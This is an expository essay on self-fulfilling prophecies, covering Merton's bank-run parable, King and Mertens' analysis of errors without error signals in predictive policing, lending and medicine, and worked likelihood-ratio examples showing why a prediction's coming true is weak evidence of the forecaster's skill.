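# How self-fulfilling prophecies hide their own errors

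## Predictions that bring about their own truth, and the mistakes they can contain

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true because someone acted on it. The term dates from 1948, and researchers in sociology, psychology, medicine, economics and machine learning have since studied the pattern, sometimes under other names. It matters to epistemology, the study of knowledge and of good reasons for belief, because people usually judge what a forecaster knows by whether the forecasts come true. If acting on a forecast helps make it true, its success is much weaker evidence of the forecaster's knowledge than it seems.

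Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell a story by the medical author Lewis Thomas about a physician in a New York hospital early in the twentieth century who was known for recognising typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed he could detect the disease from the tongue, so he felt his patients' tongues with his fingers before making his forecasts. His gloomy forecasts were invariably correct because his fingers were spreading the infection. "He was a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary," Thomas wrote, referring to the New York cook who passed on the disease without having symptoms herself.

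Thomas published this anecdote decades after the event, and "invariably" may be an exaggeration. The anecdote is still useful because the physician's forecasts were true and he reported his results honestly and counted them correctly. He was wrong about why his patients fell ill and about what would have happened to them if he had not touched them.

### The bank run and the strikebreakers

Merton (1948), the sociologist who coined the term, began *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with a sentence from an older colleague, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." People act on what they believe about a situation, and their actions have effects whether or not the belief is right. Merton focused on the narrower class of cases in which those effects make the belief true. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that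 evokes "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true".

His example is the fictional Last National Bank, which in 1932 is healthy and can quickly turn a large part of its resources into cash. One Wednesday its president, Cartwright Millingville, notices that business is unusually brisk. Two dozen men from the steel plant and the mattress factory are queuing at the tellers' windows, though their payday is Saturday. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. No bank holds enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so every withdrawal brings the rumour closer to being true. The lengthening queue persuades more people to join it, and by the end of Thursday the bank has failed.

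Once the bank has closed, anyone who spread the rumour that it was insolvent can cite the closure as proof that they were right from the start. Merton called this a "reign of error". The outcome seems to confirm the mistaken belief, so people keep acting on it.

The cases Merton cared about most concerned race. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that these workers were strikebreakers, new arrivals from the nonindustrial South who had no tradition of collective bargaining and would take jobs below the going wage. The unionists thought the facts supported this, and in a way they did. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were unemployed and barred from the unions took jobs with employers whose regular workforce was on strike. Exclusion had left them few other ways into a job. Merton argues that the exclusion led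 to the strikebreaking, because Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black members. This is decent evidence, though other things may have changed in those industries over the same years.

How often real events follow these patterns is less clear than the parable suggests. Merton could say that the Last National Bank was solvent because he invented it, but depositors and historians cannot be so sure about a real bank. The sociologist Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed the statistical work on American bank runs and found mixed evidence. Runs did force sound banks to suspend withdrawals. In the panic of 1893, the banks that suspended and later reopened had looked no different beforehand from the ones that were unaffected. But there is little evidence that runs often put solvent banks out of business permanently. Studies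 of the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 on which the parable draws, found that the banks that failed had been weaker to begin with. Solvent banks could survive because their large depositors knew more about their finances and did not panic.

Merton's 1948 paper reports that American bank suspensions fell from an average of 2,276 a year in the years around the 1929 crash to 28 a year in the twelve years after Congress introduced federal deposit insurance and other banking laws. He read the fall as a vicious circle broken by institutional change. That surely explains some of it, but earlier deposit insurance schemes in some states suggest it explains less than the statistic implies. In the 1920s, those schemes roughly halved the suspensions that regulators blamed on runs, and such suspensions were only a small share of the total.

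Biggs has a different doubt about race. Merton also argued that white Americans believed Black Americans were intellectually inferior, underfunded their schools, and then cited the poor results as proof. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if the belief helped cause the underfunding, so that white voters would have paid for equal schools if they had changed only their minds about intelligence. If the belief was mainly an excuse for hatred and fear, changing it would have changed little, and the hostility produced the poor results. The same question applies to the unionists, who may have had their own reasons for keeping competitors out.

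### Four elements

King and Mertens (2023) analyze the concept more carefully in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*. They focus on practical predictions, which people make because they have to decide something, and break the process into four elements.

First, somebody has to treat the prediction as credible. The circumstances that lead a person to do so, which King and Mertens call the prediction's credentials, may have little to do with evidence. A police captain might rely on a computer's forecast of where crime will occur because the presentation was persuasive, because other departments rely on it, because procedure requires it, or because any forecast would help and this one is available. Somebody or something then has to use the prediction. A person can use it by publishing it, assigning harder homework, sending out a patrol, or just quietly forming an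 expectation. A computer can use it without human involvement, for example by displaying an advertisement for a product it predicts will interest a shopper. Next, the system that the prediction is about must respond to this use. Finally, the predicted outcome has to occur because of that response.

The first three elements are enough for what philosophers call a reflexive prediction, meaning any prediction whose use affects what it predicts. Some reflexive predictions are self-defeating. If police send many officers to a street that a forecast marks as dangerous, and people there go elsewhere or change their behaviour, the forecast of high crime turns out false because the police acted on it.

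King and Mertens define a self-fulfilling prophecy, in short, as "a prediction with its outcome realized due to how it was employed". This is broader than Merton's definition. He wrote of public definitions of a situation, while theirs also covers a forecast that one official reads and acts on without telling anyone. He also required the belief to be false at first, and they do not. Apart from their own purposes, there is a good reason to drop this requirement, which an example from Biggs shows. Police attack an unruly crowd because they believe it is violent, and the crowd fights back. There may be no fact about whether the crowd was violent before the attack. Biggs therefore speaks of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. King and Mertens go further and include predictions whose outcomes would have occurred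 anyway.

### One pupil, several prophecies

A school example, like those in the paper, makes the reason for that last step easier to see. In September, a teacher learns that a test predicts a pupil, Anna, will get a high mark in the final exam. In June, Anna gets a high mark.

The teacher may have set Anna harder exercises, from which Anna learned a great deal, and she then wrote a fine exam. In that case, using the prediction changed the thing predicted, which King and Mertens call substantive sensitivity. Or the teacher may have taught Anna exactly as she would have anyway, but marked an adequate essay kindly because she expected Anna to do well. Using the prediction then left Anna's work unchanged and affected only how it was measured, which they call interpretive sensitivity.

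Whether lenient marking can fulfil a prediction depends on how the prediction is worded. It can easily fulfil "Anna will get a high mark", since the teacher decides the mark. It has almost no effect on whether "Anna will answer at least forty of the fifty multiple-choice questions correctly" comes true, although giving her harder exercises could still help fulfil that prediction. Wording also matters in predictive policing, the use of software to forecast which places will have high crime. More patrols should reduce crime, but a forecast of high crime can still fulfil itself if "crime" means arrests and police reports. More officers notice more of what was already going on, so the recorded rate can rise even if only the police change their behaviour.

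Self-fulfilling prophecies also differ in whether the outcome would have happened without the prediction. If Anna would otherwise have drifted through the year and got a poor mark, the prophecy was transformative, because the high mark would not have happened without it. But suppose that, without the harder exercises, she would have found some other source of motivation and got the same high mark. The prophecy still fulfilled itself, because the exercises led to her mark, but the mark did not depend on it. King and Mertens call this an operative self-fulfilling prophecy. They compare it to a carelessly lit bonfire that causes a forest fire shortly before lightning would have started one.

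In another version, Anna is so able that she writes an essay any examiner would call excellent. Her teacher expected a high mark and would have been lenient if necessary, but the essay did not need it. The expectation guaranteed the high mark but did not cause it. King and Mertens call this a self-securing prophecy and do not count it as self-fulfilling, because the prediction plays no part in explaining Anna's mark.

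For questions about knowledge, it is probably better to count both transformative and operative prophecies as self-fulfilling, even though the outcome of an operative prophecy was coming anyway. A teacher who doesn't know that her exercises raised Anna's mark misunderstands the situation just as badly whether or not Anna would have managed by another route. In *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) argue against ignoring operative prophecies, because they are enough to prevent anyone from telling a test's true positives from its false ones. Biggs in effect counts only the transformative kind, because he requires that a change in the belief would have changed the outcome.

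### Four mistakes behind a true prediction

Biggs counts a process as a self-fulfilling prophecy only if at least some of the people in it misunderstand their own part in the result. He sets out two sequences of events. In the real one, Anna's teacher believes that Anna has great ability and therefore teaches her better, which leads Anna to perform like someone with great ability. In the sequence the teacher imagines, Anna had great ability all along, which led the teacher to believe in it and treat her accordingly, and in June the ability showed.

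In both sequences, the teacher can observe only her own belief, her own conduct and Anna's result. The sequences would produce different results only if her belief were different. Had she thought Anna mediocre, Anna would have done worse in the first sequence and just as well in the second. The second, imagined sequence is plausible because people have seen many predictions that follow the facts. Pupils often do well because they are able, and banks often fail because they are insolvent. Biggs uses the misreading to exclude conventions, such as driving on the left in Britain, from self-fulfilling prophecies. Each driver keeps left because the others do, and the belief sustains itself, but no driver is mistaken about why it holds.

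"Misreading" covers several different errors, though, and it helps to keep them apart, because evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

Someone who makes a self-fulfilling prediction may wrongly believe that the outcome would have happened anyway. The typhoid physician thought his patients would develop the fever whoever examined them. Anna's teacher makes the same mistake if Anna would have drifted without the prediction.

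Someone can be right that an outcome would have happened anyway and still be wrong about what caused it. If Anna would have found her own motivation, her teacher is correct to say that she was always going to do well. But the teacher is mistaken if she attributes Anna's actual result to a gift that the test detected, because a year of harder exercises produced that result. Similarly, a patient whom the physician infected with typhoid on Monday might otherwise have caught it from bad water on Friday, but the physician would still have misdiagnosed him.

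Whether to trust the source is a separate question, because it depends on how well the test or forecaster predicts across many cases. In the Oak School experiment of the 1960s, teachers received a list of names chosen at random but presented as test results. Such a list will include some children who were going to excel anyway. A teacher may be right that those children will succeed, and right about why, but she would still be foolish to trust the list. Similarly, a well-founded test does not become a bad one because one pupil succeeded only with a teacher's extra effort.

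Finally, people can make what King and Mertens call a process mistake, in which they treat something as independent of their own activity when that activity influences it. This mistake is about the whole process, and people typically make it before there is any outcome. For example, lenders and credit scoring agencies treat "being a bad risk" as a fact they have discovered about a person, although the label makes that person's borrowing more expensive and so makes insolvency more likely.

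A process mistake can exist even when the account of the cause is correct, as in the self-securing version of Anna's story. Her teacher assumes that the marks she gives reflect only the quality of the essays. She is wrong, because she would have marked Anna up if necessary. But she didn't need to, and her explanation of this particular mark, that the essay was excellent, is true.

A prediction can also fulfill itself without anyone misreading how the outcome came about, which is the main reason to keep that misreading out of the definition. For example, doctors may withdraw life support because they expect a comatose patient to die or remain severely impaired, and the patient then dies. King and Mertens point out that this need not involve any process mistake, since everyone in the room knows that the withdrawal will lead to the death. The prognosis still fulfills itself, and the doctors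 could still be wrong to trust the test. They could also be wrong about how the patient would have fared on continued treatment, because knowing that the withdrawal led to the death doesn't tell them what would have happened without it.

Process mistakes happen easily when one group makes the predictions and another uses them. King and Mertens cite business advice that recommends this division, in which statisticians and programmers build the models and managers act on a simplified display of the results. If asked to justify the outcome, the forecasters will sincerely say that they only predicted it, and the managers will just as sincerely say that they only acted on what they had reason to expect.

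A person can also deliberately rely on other people's process mistakes by issuing a forecast to make the predicted outcome happen. This has a limit, because once everyone involved knows the forecast is meant to produce the result, they are planning rather than predicting.

### Luck, bias and missing outcomes

Unlike a lucky guess, a self-fulfilling prophecy can keep coming true because the forecaster influences the outcome. A lucky guesser has neither influence nor insight, and repetition soon exposes this. The chance of correctly calling ten coin tosses in a row is 1 in 1,024. The physician's streak was far too long for luck, and it could have continued for as long as he went on feeling tongues. A record too good to be chance therefore doesn't show whether the forecaster was perceptive or was producing the results.

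Confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see, is close to self-fulfilling prophecy. Biggs distinguishes them by whether the world really changed. The pupil must actually become a high achiever, not just seem like one to her teacher. By that standard, lenient marking is not a self-fulfilling prophecy. King and Mertens count it as one if the prediction was about the mark. The two views differ less than they seem to, because the answer depends on what the teacher predicted. If she predicted that Anna would write a brilliant essay, and Anna wrote an adequate one that the teacher thought was brilliant, then the prediction is false and the teacher is biased. If she predicted a high mark and her bias led her to give one, the prediction is still true, and the school's records will show the high mark to anyone who checks.

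A third problem, related to self-fulfilling prophecy but distinct from it, is that some outcomes are never observed. A bank that refuses a loan cannot find out whether the applicant would have defaulted. Hogarth and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and illustrate it with a personnel manager who hires by test score. The manager rejects everyone below a certain score, so he never sees how any of them would have performed. He has undistorted evidence about the people he hired but none about the rest. If the people he hires also receive excellent mentors, their performance improves because he selected them, and the test appears to have picked out better workers than it did. This effect of selection on performance is a self-fulfilling prophecy, whereas the missing outcomes alone are not.

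Both problems can occur in the same lending business. If the lender refuses an applicant, its records won't show whether that person would have repaid. If it accepts a borrower with a low score but charges a very high interest rate because of that score, and the payments cause the borrower to default, its records will show a default consistent with the score. The missing outcomes are easier to notice because a careful manager can at least count them, whereas the borrower's default looks like any other data point.

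### Hit rate and calibration

People usually check predictions by their hit rate or their calibration. The hit rate is the share of predictions that came true, and it means little unless one knows roughly how common the outcome is. If 95 of every 100 pupils pass an exam, a forecaster who always says "pass" will be right 95% of the time without helping anyone identify the pupils who will fail. Calibration is the usual check for forecasts given as probabilities, which a single case cannot show to be right or wrong, since a pupil with a 30% chance of failing may pass or fail. It measures how well the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gave 200 pupils a 30% chance of failing, about 60 of them should fail, and the frequencies should also match for pupils given a 10% or 80% chance. A forecaster who gives every pupil the average failure rate will be well calibrated,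 but will not distinguish any pupil from another. Still, King and Mertens grant that careful attention to a track record may be the best quality check available in an undertaking too complicated for anyone to understand in full. Both checks compare forecasts with outcomes without using any information about why the outcomes happened.

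## Why the outcome does not reveal the mistake

Comparing forecasts with outcomes usually works because bad forecasts tend to fail, and a failure makes people ask what went wrong. King and Mertens argue that this does not happen with a self-fulfilling prophecy. Their argument has three premises:

1. People look for mistakes mainly when an outcome surprises them.
2. A prediction that comes true does not surprise the people who believed it.
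3. A self-fulfilling prophecy comes true even if there was a mistake behind it.

If this is correct, mistakes behind self-fulfilling prophecies will usually go unnoticed. King and Mertens call them "errors without error signals". An error signal is an observed mismatch between prediction and outcome that prompts a search for mistakes. The hidden mistake could be a faulty test, a false belief about what caused the outcome, or a process mistake. The argument also applies when everyone understands how the prediction affects the outcome. Doctors who know that a patient will die because they withdraw life support still get no error signal if the prognosis was wrong.

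### Three police captains

King and Mertens illustrate this with an invented police force. A large city hires data scientists to forecast each day which locations will have high crime, and the precinct captains trust the forecasts. Then a software update introduces a bug that makes the forecasts essentially random. Nobody notices, and the captains keep using them for a month.

A police captain sends extra officers to the locations that her software flags, so they record more crime there. Some forecasts still fail, because the extra officers don't always find anything. But over the month, the flagged locations have more recorded crime than similar unflagged ones, and she is pleased with the software.

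Captain Rotation uses the forecasts differently. Patrolling dangerous places is hard work, and she wants to share it fairly, so she rotates officers through the flagged locations. She keeps the amount of patrolling at each location the same, so the forecasts don't affect how much crime is recorded. At the end of the month, the flagged locations look no worse than the rest. This surprises her, and she may stop relying on the forecasts, or at least tell the data scientists that something is wrong.

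Captain Avoidance wants to reduce stress among her officers, so she sends them away from the flagged locations. With few officers there to record crime, recorded crime falls. Her forecasts fail too, which gives her a reason to investigate as well.

The same worthless forecasts can look very different depending on how each captain assigns patrols. Suppose every location would produce 20 crime reports a month under normal patrols, 30 with extra officers and 12 with fewer. Only Captain Deployment sees the difference she expected, with 30 reports in flagged locations and 20 elsewhere, or fewer than 20 if she took the extra officers from there. Captain Rotation sees 20 in both groups, and Captain Avoidance sees 12 in flagged locations and 20 elsewhere.

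Captain Rotation has the best evidence of the three, although she wasn't trying to test the software. She happened to use the forecasts in a way that did not affect recorded crime, so her figures would have shown more crime in the flagged locations if the forecasts had been good.

The failure of Captain Avoidance's forecasts is weaker evidence against the software than it looks. They might well have failed even if the software had worked perfectly, because she removed the people who record crime. She knows that something is wrong, but she can't tell from the figures whether the fault lies in the forecasts or in how she used them. If she blames the software, she will be right this time, but the same reasoning could lead her to discard software that works. King and Mertens claim only that the failure perhaps lets her notice her own process mistake, which seems about right.

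On one view, most reflexive predictions (those that affect their own outcomes) are self-defeating to some degree. Acting on a forecast usually changes the thing it is about, which makes the forecast less likely to come true and so produces a surprise. Self-fulfilling prophecies are the exception because acting on them makes the outcome match the prediction.

### Whether surprise makes people look

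Some psychological evidence bears on the claim that people look for mistakes mainly when something surprises them. Weiner (1985), in *"Spontaneous" causal thinking*, reviewed studies of when people ask, without prompting from an experimenter, why something happened. He described the evidence as equivocal but listed unexpected events and missed goals among the triggers.

The missed goals could be a problem for King and Mertens's argument, because many self-fulfilling prophecies predict something bad, such as a loan default or a patient's death. If people asked why a bad outcome happened even when they had expected it, these prophecies would attract scrutiny.

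Kanazawa (1992), in *Outcome or expectancy?*, argued that bad outcomes do not by themselves lead people to think spontaneously about causes. Earlier studies had either asked participants for explanations, so the search for causes was not spontaneous, or failed to vary outcome and expectancy properly. In a better controlled experiment with 44 participants, only unexpectedness had an independent effect on spontaneous thinking about causes. A second experiment, with 100 participants, found that whether the outcome was good or bad did matter when the search was not spontaneous. The first result supports the argument that people look for errors when an outcome surprises them, though an experiment with 44 people can easily miss a modest effect. The findings are also compatible with official inquiries into deaths or bankruptcies that many people expected, because somebody can demand an inquiry whether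 or not the outcome was a surprise.

The most direct test comes from economics. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) reports an experiment run within a recruitment process for research jobs at the World Bank. Candidates first read about six trials in which matching teaching to pupils' level had raised test scores. They then analysed data from a made-up trial of a similar programme in two states. The data used 99 to mark a missing test score, as stated in the accompanying notes. The correct estimate of the programme's effect was about zero in both states, but candidates who forgot to remove the 99s would find that it had clearly raised scores in one state and clearly lowered them in the other.

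Ferman and Finamor randomised which state each candidate analysed first. Everyone could make the same mistake, but it initially led to an expected result for half of them and an unexpected one for the other half. Among nearly 800 candidates who had shown they could run a regression, 7.8% of those facing the expected result noticed the 99s at the first question. Using the answers for both states, an unexpected result increased the share who noticed by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of about 18%.

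The gap is in the direction that would support the argument, but the evidence is borderline. If surprise made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time. The comparison the researchers had planned used only the first question and gave a gap of about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. They thought of using the second question only after running the experiment.

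More strikingly, roughly nine in ten candidates missed the error whichever result they got. A self-fulfilling prophecy removes the surprise that could prompt someone to look for a mistake, but that prompt may often be weak. Captain Rotation might therefore dismiss her figures and carry on. In her favour, she sees the forecasts fail for a month, whereas the candidates saw one odd number during a job application.

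Researchers recognise this pattern. *Error detection bias in research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes checking code carefully only after it gives a result that doesn't fit, and sometimes finding a mistake. Infants may do something similar. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* cites studies in which infants saw a ball appear to roll through a solid wall, then learned more about the ball and chose to explore it, for example by banging it.

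A more famous example has weaker evidence behind it. The physicist Richard Feynman said that after Robert Millikan published a slightly low value for the charge on the electron, later physicists looked hard for errors when their results were far above his but "didn't look so hard" when they were close. As a result, in Feynman's account, the published values rose only gradually. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collected the measurements and found little sign of this gradual rise. Millikan's value was 1.592 (in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) and the modern one is 1.602. By 1931 an X-ray experiment had reported 1.603. Apart from a review article, SciPython counts only two experiments by methods other than Millikan's that seem tied to his value, and the error range of one includes the modern figure.

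It is fairly safe to say that surprise makes people more likely to look for mistakes, but much less safe to say that they look only when surprised or that they find the mistake once they start.

### How much a true prediction is worth as evidence

Self-fulfilment also reduces the evidence available to even a careful searcher. King and Mertens make their case in words, so the calculation below is not theirs, and its numbers are only illustrative.

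Let *p* be the chance that a predicted outcome would have occurred anyway. A good source of predictions has a high *p*, because it picks out cases in which the outcome really was coming. Let *s* be the strength of self-fulfilment, meaning the chance that acting on a prediction produces the outcome in a case where it would otherwise not have occurred. Suppose also that acting on a prediction never prevents an outcome that was coming anyway. A prediction can then come true in two ways. With probability *p*, the outcome was coming regardless. With probability 1 − *p* it was not, but acting on the prediction produces it in a fraction *s* of those cases. So:

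chance that the prediction comes true = *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*

The table compares a good source (*p* = 0.9) with a poor one (*p* = 0.3), assuming that people act on both in the same way, so that *s* is the same. It shows what an observer can learn from predictions that come true (hits) and predictions that fail (misses).

| Strength *s* | Hits, good source | Hits, poor source | One hit favours the good source by | Ten straight hits favour it by | One miss favours the poor source by |
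|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 30% | 3 to 1 | about 59,000 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 65% | 1.46 to 1 | about 44 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 98% | 86% | 1.14 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | (no misses) |

The odds in the table are likelihood ratios. A ratio of 3 to 1 means that a hit is three times as probable if the source is good as if it is poor. An observer multiplies her earlier odds by this ratio once for each hit, provided the cases are independent. Suppose she initially thinks the source is equally likely to be good or poor, and then sees ten hits. If *s* = 0, she should be almost certain that the source is good. At *s* = 0.8 she should be about 79% sure, and at *s* = 1 she should still be at 50%.

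An observer who doesn't realise that the predictions are fulfilling themselves will treat evidence worth 3.7 to 1 as if it were worth 59,000 to 1. A poor source would get ten straight predictions right about six times in a million without self-fulfilment, but about 22% of the time at *s* = 0.8.

Unlike a hit, a miss is just as informative when predictions are self-fulfilling. A prediction fails only if the outcome was not coming anyway and acting on the prediction did not produce it, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*). Since 1 − *s* is the same for both sources, it cancels when their miss rates are compared, leaving 0.7 against 0.1. A miss therefore counts against the source as heavily at *s* = 0.8 as at *s* = 0. But misses become rarer. At *s* = 0.8, the good source misses 2% of the time and the poor one 14%, so someone relying on the poor source will wait about seven predictions on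 average for the first miss, instead of one or two without self-fulfilment. If she dismisses that miss as bad luck, she ignores the most informative evidence she has.

Partial self-fulfilment slows learning a lot but doesn't stop it. Even at *s* = 0.8, the poor source should miss about 14 times in 100 predictions and the good one about twice, so they are easy to tell apart over a record that long. But reaching a given level of confidence takes roughly six to nine times as many predictions as at *s* = 0.

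But this assumes that the observer knows *s*, and she usually won't. Suppose she knows only that a source's predictions come true 86% of the time. It could be a poor source with *p* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.8, a decent one with *p* = 0.72 and *s* = 0.5, or a good one with *p* = 0.86 whose predictions have no influence. With a longer record, she can measure the 86% more precisely, but she still can't tell which of these is true. For that, she needs other information about the effects of acting on the predictions. This seems to be a deeper problem than the lack of surprise, because it remains even for an observer who suspects everything and checks every case.

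The assumption that *s* is the same for both sources also matters. It is reasonable when one organisation handles all predictions in the same way, but it fails when people act more forcefully on one source than on another, perhaps because it is presented more persuasively. If the poor source has *s* = 0.95 and the good one has *s* = 0.5, the poor source's predictions come true 96.5% of the time and the good source's 95%. The poor source then has the better record, and each hit counts very slightly in its favour.

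The same arithmetic applies to Captain Avoidance. Suppose that acting on a prediction never produces the outcome, but prevents it in 80% of the cases where it would otherwise have happened. The good source's predictions then come true 18% of the time and the poor source's 6%. The poor source misses only about 1.15 times as often as the good one, so a miss is weak evidence that a source is poor. Strong self-defeat therefore hides the quality of a source about as well as strong self-fulfilment does. The advantage of self-defeating predictions is that a record of mostly failed predictions makes people investigate, and an investigation can turn up information that the record does not contain.

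The bottom row of the table also helps explain operative self-fulfilling prophecies, which bring about an outcome that was coming anyway. Suppose doctors withdraw life support from every patient with a bad test result, and every such patient dies. Perhaps all of them would have died on continued treatment too, in which case no prophecy changed an outcome. The deaths are still no evidence that the test was right, because the patients would also have died if it had been wrong. Here *s* is 1, even though it made no difference in any of these cases. This is why Mertens and colleagues refuse to ignore operative prophecies. Researchers can normally learn from discrepancies between old prognoses and what happened to the patients, but these prognoses produce none.

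### Other ways to find the mistake

So far the observer has known only whether each prediction came true. In practice people know more, and they can discover a mistake in several ways even when no prediction has failed.

The second premise applies only to people who believed the prediction. An officer who knows that a flagged street is quiet will be surprised when the month's figures show otherwise, and she might ask where the extra reports came from. But she might instead make the natural mistake of concluding that the software is a better guide to the street than her own experience.

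People can also inspect the mechanism without waiting for outcomes. King and Mertens accept that Captain Deployment could have worked out in advance how extra patrols would affect her figures, and perhaps should have. Critics of real predictive policing have worked out this effect without needing a false forecast. King and Mertens quote an attorney for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who observed that more police in an area almost always means more arrests there. The bug is even easier to find, because a programmer could discover it by testing the code, without any crime figures.

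An independent measurement can show that a prediction has distorted the record, but it can't show what would have happened to someone whom the prediction really changed. If Captain Deployment compared arrests with a measure of crime that didn't depend on patrols, such as a survey of residents, she would find that the flagged streets were ordinary, because her officers changed only how much crime got recorded. But in the version of Anna's story in which harder exercises taught her more, a second exam marked by a stranger would give the same result as the first.

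The size and timing of an outcome can also reveal its cause. Sending patrols to a street can easily fulfil a forecast of "high crime", but it is much harder to fulfil a forecast of twelve burglaries this way, because extra officers will mostly find offences that are discovered by searching, such as drug possession. If reports jump on the day the patrols arrive and drop when they leave, the patrols are a likely cause. A colleague of the typhoid physician could have noticed that patients tended to fall ill a typical incubation period after the physician had felt their tongues.

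A prediction's effect on the outcome also varies with circumstances, sometimes enough to change direction. *Price as Focal Point (2026)* examines this in prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections and others read the prices as probabilities. The paper predicts that a price will fulfil itself when people see it as credible and lasting, when no rival signal such as a poll competes with it, and when journalists cite that market more than others. The same price can defeat itself if the favourite's supporters think victory is certain and stay at home, or if the other side mobilises in response. A source whose influence changes like this will sometimes be visibly wrong, and comparing those occasions with its successes could help show how it influenced the outcomes.

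These points leave the main argument weaker than it first sounds. When a self-fulfilling prophecy comes true, that alone won't reveal the mistake behind it, and people who trusted the prediction will have less reason than usual to look at other evidence. But this doesn't show that the mistake is undetectable.

### When checking the record makes things worse

King and Mertens reply that the mechanism can be hard to inspect. The police captains example is easy to understand because it is simple, but people most want predictions in situations they don't understand well, where a prediction's influence is also hard to see. Machine learning makes this more common because it is good at finding patterns in data but often doesn't explain why they hold. The track record is then the only practical check. Controlled studies that withhold the prediction in some cases could reveal the problem, but urgent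 decisions often can't wait for them.

King and Mertens call the result specious quality assurance. An organisation can check every prediction carefully and honestly, using the best method it has, and still approve a faulty source. They think this is in one respect worse than having no check, because a good record discourages people from checking the source again.

Such a check can fail badly. Using the earlier numbers, suppose an organisation tries out each source on ten predictions and keeps those that get at least nine right. A good source (*p* = 0.9) with no influence on outcomes passes about 74% of the time. A poor source (*p* = 0.3) with no influence passes about once in 7,000 attempts, so the test screens out ordinary bad forecasters very well. But a poor source with *s* = 0.8 passes about 58% of the time. If poor sources were common to begin with, nearly all of those that passed would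 be self-fulfilling. The organisation would have good reason to believe it had screened out the bad forecasters, but it would have kept the ones whose errors it can't see.

It is unclear how often this happens. King and Mertens give no estimate, but their view that reflexivity usually interferes with predictions gives some reason for optimism. In a complicated system, an action affects the predicted outcome through many people and events, and there is no general reason why it should push that outcome in the predicted direction. The complexity that hides the influence may also weaken it. The reply is most convincing where a prediction affects the outcome fairly directly but is itself hard to evaluate. Withdrawing life support because of a brain test is an example, since everyone understands what withdrawal does but it is hard to tell whether the test was right.

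### Nobody has to answer for an expected outcome

Because a forecast that comes true gives no sign of error, managers usually don't ask anyone to explain it, as they would if it had failed and done harm. Captain Deployment's patrols raised recorded crime on streets that a faulty program chose at random, and people there may have acquired criminal records that similar people elsewhere did not. King and Mertens point out that neither she nor anyone else is likely to have to answer for this, because the figures match what everyone expected.

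Captain Avoidance's use of the forecasts also distorted crime figures, but she is much more likely to have to explain herself because her forecasts visibly failed. So how closely people get questioned depends partly on whether their influence happened to push the outcome toward the prediction, which has little to do with how careless they were or how much harm they did.

If someone questions a self-fulfilling prediction, the specious checks make a good defence. A forecaster can point to a record of accuracy, and a manager can say she verified that record before relying on it. Both may be telling the truth. King and Mertens think there is some accountability where people understand their own influence, as doctors do when they withdraw life support.

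King and Mertens see no quick fix. They compare the problem to implicit bias, where people may not be fully accountable for attitudes they don't know they have, but can still try to become more aware of them and how they work. Khosrowi and colleagues (2025) argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that when a predictive system affects what it predicts, its developers, the organisations that use it and the regulators who oversee it all acquire new responsibilities. They add that researchers on the ethics of algorithms have given these responsibilities little attention compared with bias and discrimination.

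Responsibilities of this kind would matter most to the people the predictions are about. A resident of a flagged street can object to constant patrols even if the forecast comes true. But if she complains, Captain Deployment can show her a month of figures in which crime on her street was high, as predicted. To answer that, she would need to know what the figures would have been without the patrols.

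## What people learn from outcomes they helped to cause

A month of matching figures doesn't correct Captain Deployment's mistake, and it makes her trust the software more. Psychologists noticed this pattern in experts decades before predictive policing. Research on clinical judgment had found that experienced people often predicted badly, in some settings no better than chance, but were very confident in their predictions. This was puzzling because experience should have reduced their confidence if it corrects mistakes.

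In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain what makes people confident in their judgments. They looked at judgments people make to choose between actions, such as which applicant to hire. People later use the outcome of the action to decide how good the judgment was. In their model, confidence depends on how often the feedback is positive or negative and on how much each kind matters to the person. This is a sensible way to learn, but skill is only one of several sources of positive feedback.

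### What goes into a hit rate

When a personnel manager hires by test score, whether his hires do well depends partly on the test's validity (how closely scores track later performance), the base rate (the share of all applicants who would do well), and how selective he can be. It also depends on what the firm does with people after hiring them, which Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, call a treatment effect.

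The numbers in the table are illustrative and based on bell-shaped distributions. The weak test has a correlation of 0.3 with performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Test | Applicants who would do well | Whom he hires | Mentoring | Hires who do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 50% | anyone | none | 50% |
| Weak | 50% | top half | none | 60% |
| Weak | 50% | top tenth | none | 71% |
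| Useless | 80% | anyone | none | 80% |
| Useless | 80% | anyone | rescues half of those who would fail | 90% |

The manager with the best record uses a worthless test. Nine in ten of his hires succeed because he has good applicants and good mentors. Another manager can tell applicants apart to some extent with a weak test, but only seven in ten of his hires succeed, even when he picks the top tenth. He would look less able still if he had fewer applicants for each job. If he had to hire half of them, the same test would give him six successes in ten.

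Neither manager sees how the applicants he turned away would have done, which would show whether his test works. If the manager with the weak test had hired everybody, 71% of the top-scoring tenth would have done well, compared with about 48% of the rest. With the useless test, high and low scorers would have done equally well.

People don't naturally look for the missing evidence either. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments by the psychologist William Estes in which people remembered the results of simulated opinion polls as counts, not proportions. A manager who thinks this way remembers eighteen good hires. To work out his success rate, he must also remember the hires who failed, and to judge the test, he must consider the applicants he rejected and never met again. Einhorn and Hogarth connect this with a broader reluctance to look for evidence against one's own view, which training had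 mostly failed to change.

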